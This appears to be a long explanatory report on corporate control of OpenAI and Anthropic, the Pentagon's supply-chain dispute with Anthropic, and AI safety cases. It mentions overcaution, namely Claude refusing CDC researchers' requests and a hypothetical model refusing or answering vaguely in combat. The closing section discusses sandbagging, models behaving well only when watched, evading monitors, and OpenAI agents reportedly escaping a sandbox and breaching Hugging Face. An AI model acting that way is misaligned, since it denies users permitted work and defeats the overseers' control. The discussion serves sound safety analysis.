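OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In a recapitalisation completed on 28 October 2025, it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold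 over 15 years.

The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. This power comes from special voting rights, so it does not shrink when OpenAI sells shares to new investors and the foundation's ownership percentage falls.

OpenAI needed the two attorneys general on its side because American states supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. OpenAI's non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The main terms on safety were these:

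- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
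- The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

This veto is unusually strong on paper, but nearly all the foundation's initial directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, and the warrant gives it a further interest in rapid growth. The explicit power to halt covers releases, so it is less clear what the committee could do about a research agent that OpenAI uses only internally.

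The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release. Soon after the recapitalisation, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it attributed the decision to the company's own standards, Bloomberg (2026) reported. The committee may still have influence, since managers might not propose a release they expect it to refuse, but outsiders cannot tell whether its veto affects release decisions.

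### OpenAI's postponed listing

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for stock market listings. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that in the same fortnight both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation and released new flagship models.

In an interview published on 12 September, Altman called a listing at that time "ill-advised" and ruled one out before 2027. OpenAI attributes the decision to safety, but TheWrap reports that Altman said in November that the company still plans to go public. There were also commercial reasons to wait. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic, and The Business Times reports that volatile markets were leading other companies to postpone their offerings. Safety may have been decisive, but the only evidence for that is OpenAI's own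 account.

OpenAI avoids quarterly earnings reports and a daily share price by staying private, but it still needs money. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Private investors have as much reason as public ones to care whether the latest model is competitive. Because OpenAI postponed its listing, its filing also remains confidential, so outsiders cannot read the kind of disclosures that Anthropic had to publish for prospective shareholders about its obligations and its training delay.

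### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic issued five classes of stock, described in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which separate voting power from ownership.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
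| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the single Class F share. Four people can therefore outvote all the other shareholders on general matters, including shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

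The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and are experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but the directors it chooses could. It also cannot directly stop a release, and replacing directors is a slow way to influence a decision that may take only weeks. Under the safety policy of February 2026, it must also approve certain risk reports (see the previous section).

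The founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees, as thezvi points out. He adds that its trustees look better suited to corporate governance than to judging AI safety. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee, and that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is Dario Amodei's sister. A separate safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

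Anthropic is therefore well protected from shareholders who want faster releases. But the founders, who hold most of the power, are also among its largest shareholders, and the structure protects them equally from shareholders who want more caution. Anthropic warned in the filing that its decisions might conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. Demand for the offering still exceeded $500 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.

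### What directors may do for safety, and who can hold them to it

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may spend money on safety if they can reasonably connect the expense to shareholders' long-term interests, and courts seldom second-guess them. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation may go further, because they must weigh shareholders' interests alongside the company's public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

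Suppose that a two-month delay would cost a developer $1 billion and remove a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion and everybody else $200 billion. For shareholders alone, the delay is worth $200 million, a fifth of what it costs. If directors also count the harm to other people, it is worth $2.2 billion. An ordinary company's board could still defend the delay by pointing to the company's reputation or to the regulation that an accident might bring, but a public benefit corporation's board can rely on the harm to others directly.

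The same freedom makes the duty difficult to enforce. Under Delaware's statute, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself make a director "interested". A shareholder who sued over money lost through a careful delay would therefore probably fail, as would one who sued because they thought the board had released a model too early.

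Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, though anyone a model harms may be able to sue on other grounds. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which for Anthropic would have been worth about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation. In a listed company, they need only $2 million worth of shares, or 2% if that is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so the listing allowed many more shareholders to sue, including any who might want to challenge a reckless release.

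OpenAI's duty is stricter on paper, because its directors may not consider shareholders' money when they decide a safety matter. Its effect depends largely on who decides what counts as a safety matter, since a company could present the timing of a release as a commercial question. But the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI's foundation neglects its charitable purpose, a power they lack over Anthropic because no charity controls it. Bonta already sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its containment of experimental systems.

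### The share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the largest IPO on record. About $79.4 billion of this went to Anthropic before fees. The banks that managed the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which lifted the total to $93.5 billion. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar rights. Its value briefly approached $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

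| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| 24 November | Fell to $75.61, closed at $81.91 |
| 27 November | Closed at $91.88 |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45 |

Anthropic's shares closed below their offer price on 24 November, Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The Straits Times linked the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares and to worries about high valuations and the cost of data centres. The shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

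One day's share price is not enough to show that investors rewarded the delay. The shares had already risen by 12% between 24 and 27 November, before the announcement. The closing price on the 30th also doesn't show whether that day's rise came before or after investors had read Amodei's essay. The essay contained other news, including proposals for regulation that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, which investors may have liked more than the delay. They had also known since October that Anthropic had put off pretraining a frontier model by more than a month, so some of the announcement may not have been new to them.

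To isolate the effect of an announcement, researchers usually estimate how a share normally moves with the market and its sector, then look for an unusual movement on the day. This requires a long price history and preferably many similar announcements. Anthropic had traded for only six days, in an exceptionally turbulent market. On 23 November, for example, Nvidia's shares rose by 31% after the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Other AI shares then rallied, but Anthropic's did not.

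AI shares around the world had fallen earlier, on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown. This does not show that investors punish caution either, because Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing on the day the essay appeared, and Anthropic had no public share price.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted at the time that investors would object to such calls, because the companies were not proposing to stop training models or using computing power. If he is right, investors may tolerate a six-week delay because they expect the spending and releases to continue, and they could react very differently to an indefinite pause.

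## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

Governments put pressure on AI developers as customers as well as regulators. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which now calls itself the Department of War, barred Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. The two sides disagreed about what the Pentagon could do with Claude, not about when Anthropic would release it. But the lawsuits that followed made private emails, contract terms and internal memos public, and these show in unusual detail how a defence ministry deals with a frontier developer.

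### From contract to ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. The full $200 million would have been less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

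Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

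In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions, which Amodei defended in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed account of one person's life.

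The argument about weapons is a safety argument in the usual sense because it depends on how Claude performs, and it will weaken as models become more reliable. The argument about surveillance is not a safety argument in that sense. It will get stronger as models become more capable, though legislators could settle it by changing the law.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He did not call such weapons illegal, and American law does not ban them. If his statement was accurate, Anthropic's exclusions would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. But the Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could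 carry out, and Anthropic did not want to rely on a policy that officials could change.

Anthropic's position was weakest on exceptions to its usage policy. Michael wrote in March 2026 that the company had claimed an "approval role" in operations. He later told the court that he meant a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy, but a commander with only minutes to act could hardly rely on calling the company for an exception.

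On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that the company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

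Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, using two laws that allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier. Anthropic had to challenge the determinations in separate courts and did so on 9 March.

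| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress passed in 2010 to protect military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
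| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Against Anthropic, 25 September 2026 |

Both determinations rested largely on a four-page memo by Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

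The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under § 3252. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion while they considered it. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with courts interfering in how the military obtained AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The two rulings left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, MeriTalk explained.

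### The ruling for Anthropic

In her final ruling, Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. She read the law as aimed at hidden sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

The government had also abandoned much of its technical case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. Anthropic had presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the model does not change on its own. Anthropic can change the model's behaviour only by training a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded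 that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Lin did not believe that this distrust explained the ban. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was exceptionally good at cybersecurity. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also found that Hegseth had denied Anthropic a hearing before he acted and had not seriously considered milder measures. The government conceded that no law authorised him to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

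The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and Lin treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier as undisputed. Even a complete victory would therefore protect a developer only from punishment for its terms, not from lost sales.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

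### The ruling against Anthropic

A month later the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive. The definition, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

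The majority ruled against Anthropic even though the company has no access to installed models. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority considered it unrealistic to expect the Pentagon to keep using an old one indefinitely. The judges also saw evidence that Anthropic's restrictions might interfere with the government's work. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, this operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

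Neither incident is strong evidence about Claude Gov. Lin's order records that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. It also records that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

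The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. The Pentagon had not given Anthropic advance notice, but the judges held that any error was harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind. They rejected the free-speech claim because they concluded that Hegseth had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it advocated AI regulation.

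Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that the word covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She did not believe that Congress meant the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

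The definitions are worded differently, so the two courts could both be right about them, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252. But the courts also disagree about why Hegseth acted, and since he made both determinations on the same day and from the same memo, both explanations can hardly be right. The majority's explanation fits the loss of the contract well, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being excluded. It does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, and Lin's explanation fits that order better.

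### Could a supplier's restrictions fail soldiers?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a model could fail during an operation. Suppose an air-defence unit uses a model to distinguish incoming drones from civilian aircraft. The supplier then trains a new version to be more cautious about lethal force, and the Pentagon's tests do not reveal the change. During an attack, the model refuses to classify a target or gives a deliberately vague answer. The soldiers are in danger even though the supplier meant no harm. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon raised the possibility in court that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the majority found the concern reasonable.

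The argument is stronger because a model's internals are hard to read. At the May hearing, Katsas said that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon can prove by inspecting the weights that Claude has no hidden, unwanted refusals.

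However, this concern applies to every supplier's models. Training can make a model refuse requests even if its supplier has signed an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic's two exclusions, in contrast, would not have made Claude stop working. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic might never have found out, or it might have complained, sued or declined to renew the contract. The argument therefore supports testing models thoroughly, securing the right to keep using an approved version, having a second supplier, and replacing a supplier whose terms do not suit the Pentagon. It gives much less support to treating that supplier as a security threat.

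Michael also described the restrictions more broadly than the court record does. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, but Lin found that Anthropic had insisted on only two exclusions. If Michael reads the ban on lethal autonomous warfare as covering most battlefield software, the two sides disagreed about its scope as well as about who should decide, and clearer wording might have settled part of the dispute.

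The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), doubts that the D.C. Circuit's reasoning has a natural limit. It asks whether supply-chain risks now include a logistics company that will not send unprotected staff into a war zone, or a cloud provider that cuts off customers who do not pay. Either company could deny the military something it needs without any hostile motive.

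### The rehearing petition and the cost so far

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute filed against a rehearing and used Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI as an argument. It also reports that the government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

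Full-court rehearings are rare, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers one likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

The exclusion under § 4713 remains in force, though it is narrower than the one Hegseth originally announced. A contractor may have to stop using Claude in its Pentagon work, but the exclusion does not automatically cover the contractor's other business, according to Mondaq. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

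Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Yet Anthropic raised a record sum from investors in November with the exclusion still in place. The company could evidently withstand losing the Pentagon's business. But its fundraising is little evidence of whether a developer could withstand the full ban, because Lin's injunction had by then protected Anthropic from the wider ban for almost eight months.

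### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

Hegseth could do without Anthropic because, as he told its representatives, many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work hours after the ban. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but published three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It also kept control of its safety software, restricted the models to the cloud, and arranged for cleared OpenAI staff to stay involved.

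The contract wording OpenAI published was weaker than those headline limits. The clause on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so a change of policy could loosen it. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, but the weapons clause supports part of his complaint.

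xAI also accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February 2026, and it announced no exclusions of its own. Google reportedly followed in April. Press accounts of its agreement describe language disclaiming any intention to use its AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. They also report that Google has no right to veto lawful operations, which was the point on which Anthropic and the Pentagon had parted.

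Google had abandoned a much broader restriction before the dispute began. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development. No official had publicly threatened to exclude Google, so competition and the prospect of defence work were apparently enough to prompt the change.

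The Pentagon lost little by excluding Anthropic, since three competitors offered similar models on terms it would accept. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some military work but could not stop the Pentagon from using other frontier models for it. The same problem undermines a pause by one company when its competitors continue.

### Does military demand bring releases forward?

None of this shows that the Pentagon made anyone release a model sooner. The most direct evidence of pressure on timing is the strategy in which Hegseth demanded the "any lawful use" clause. He also asked there for the newest models to reach Pentagon staff within 30 days of public release, made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers, and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A supplier that wants defence contracts therefore has a reason to hurry. But the 30 days begin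 at public release, so the rule shortens the time for military testing and leaves the release date to the developer.

Claude Gov shows that defence demand can change what a developer builds. Anthropic trained separate models for national security customers and relaxed its terms for them. There is no sign that this work sped up the release of any public version of Claude, and it might have taken staff away from one. Military customers also add their own checks, such as the 18-month vetting and the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run on each new version.

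Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. News reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying the model in April, weeks after the ban. Michael told CNBC in May that the model was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws. This is good evidence that agencies wanted the newest model badly enough to work around a political dispute. It does little to show that they hastened its release, since the public could not use the model at that stage. Limited access could even make it easier to delay a general release, because the most powerful customer would no longer need one.

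The Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker quotes. Trump's order had allowed six months to phase Claude out, which partly explains the continued use. The episode also shows how hard it is to remove a model that staff already rely on. This dependence could create pressure to keep supplying upgrades, although the models involved here were already in service.

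Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the ban, though officials often cite it when they argue for faster AI development. Both men described the dispute as a matter of military authority and of obstruction by a politically hostile company.

The evidence that military demand leads developers to release models to the public earlier is therefore weak. The public record contains no case in which a developer moved a release date to meet a defence deadline. However, that record comes mostly from litigation about one company's terms, and might not include a private request to deliver a model sooner. The evidence is much stronger that the Pentagon can influence which restrictions remain in a contract and which agencies see a model before the public does.

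## What a safety argument must show, and what interpretability can supply

Amodei would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because, he argued, the model was not yet reliable enough. His refusal raises the question of how to establish that a model is reliable enough for a dangerous job. Developers of research agents face the same question and increasingly answer it with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments, so a critic must be able to challenge each step.

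### The claim

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that designs and runs machine-learning experiments for vetted customers, working for days without supervision. Its safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be wrong, for example that the agent, with no internet access and a monitor checking its actions, will cause fewer than one serious incident in a million runs. The developer then lists the ways the claim could fail and must address each with its own argument. The agent might, for instance, steal a customer's data or plant a hidden flaw in a model it is training.

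Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment and stating the conditions in which the system will operate, as Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. If they draw the boundary too tightly, nobody deals with the risks left outside it, and if they draw it too widely, they become responsible for things they cannot control. Long doubts that these methods transfer easily to advanced AI, and both steps are hard for a research agent. If the agent helps to train another model, the developer can leave that model outside the boundary and ignore the harm that worries people most, or include it and have to argue that a system that does not exist yet is safe. The operating conditions are also hard to state, because customers buy a research agent to do things that nobody has specified in advance.

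### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument and orders them by how powerful the AI is. This section applies each one to the hidden flaw.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent lacks the skill to plant a flaw that reviewers would miss | It fails at the task even with good tools and many attempts | It underperformed on purpose, or the testers got too little out of it |
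| Control | Safeguards would catch the flaw or limit the damage | Testers make a model attack the safeguards, and it fails | The real agent finds an attack that the testers missed |
| Trustworthiness | The agent could plant the flaw but will not try | Behaviour in tests and real use, training records, readings of its internals | It behaves well only when it expects someone to check |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser vouches for the agent | The adviser's record on questions people can check | The adviser shares the agent's faults |

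*Inability* is the easiest of these to test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established and predicts that early safety cases will rely on them. But once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer has to argue that it will not use them to cause unacceptable harm. Methods for making that argument were not established in 2024, and developers will need them at the point when mistakes can do more harm.

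In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imaginary model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or that it could cheat on their tests. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release that model but that its process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra with a High rating for self-improvement, so it can no longer argue that its best public model is too weak to matter in AI research.

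*Control* arguments assume the worst about the model's intentions. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations, sketched such an argument for a hypothetical agent that might leak secrets from the AI company using it. A red team (people who play the attacker) builds a version of the agent that tries to leak data, and tests it against the safeguards in a copy of the workplace. The developer then has to show that the red team brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

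OpenAI collects evidence of this kind. The company says it continually sets teams of its strongest models to break out of its own sandboxes. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and that staff should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within another 30. An agent could therefore act for an hour before anyone stops it, even if OpenAI meets both targets. According to Business Today, when OpenAI replayed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the engineers knew which attack they were trying to catch, and the recorded agents could not change their tactics in response.

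Control arguments also weaken as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that these arguments work only if the red team's best attack is at least as good as any the model could devise, an assumption that is hard to defend once the model is as capable as a human expert.

The remaining argument is then *trustworthiness*, unless the developer defers to another AI. In November 2026 Apollo Research began testing an argument of this type inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable traces, clean results from tests and internal use are much weaker evidence. Apollo has a team of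 six for four months, and thezvi objects that the outside assessors have no access to Slack and can speak only to certain employees.

OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on sandboxes during training. But it says that alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access. A research agent inside the company needs access to be useful, so its developer relies most on the argument with the weakest evidence, which is that the model is aligned.

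Developers already practise a mild form of *deference*. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review the alignment report on Claude Opus 4.7, and published the model's comment that the evaluation had taken place under time pressure and left some things unexplained. That comment was useful, but a favourable one would have been harder to interpret, because models from one family may share blind spots.

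### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines are mostly about control and trustworthiness. Developers should clean up tasks that teach models to cheat, test alignment throughout training, contain the model and monitor it.

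ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also reports OpenAI's proposals on who can stop a training run. Several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the run's safety case, and each should have a veto. The managers responsible for the run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model has touched, including data it generated and answers it graded, which matters a great deal when models help build their successors.

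The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers them well ahead of current practice but doubts that following them all would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt supports the argument that the system can be controlled but is direct evidence that it is not trustworthy.

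AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly concludes that capabilities across the wider field have outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially now that risks arise during development.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Much of the evidence that an agent is trustworthy is a count of test runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. The usual shortcut for this upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

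A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. To support the developer's claim of less than one failure in a million, the testers would need about three million clean runs. At eight hours each, those runs would take roughly 2,700 years of agent time, which the developer would have to spread over many machines.

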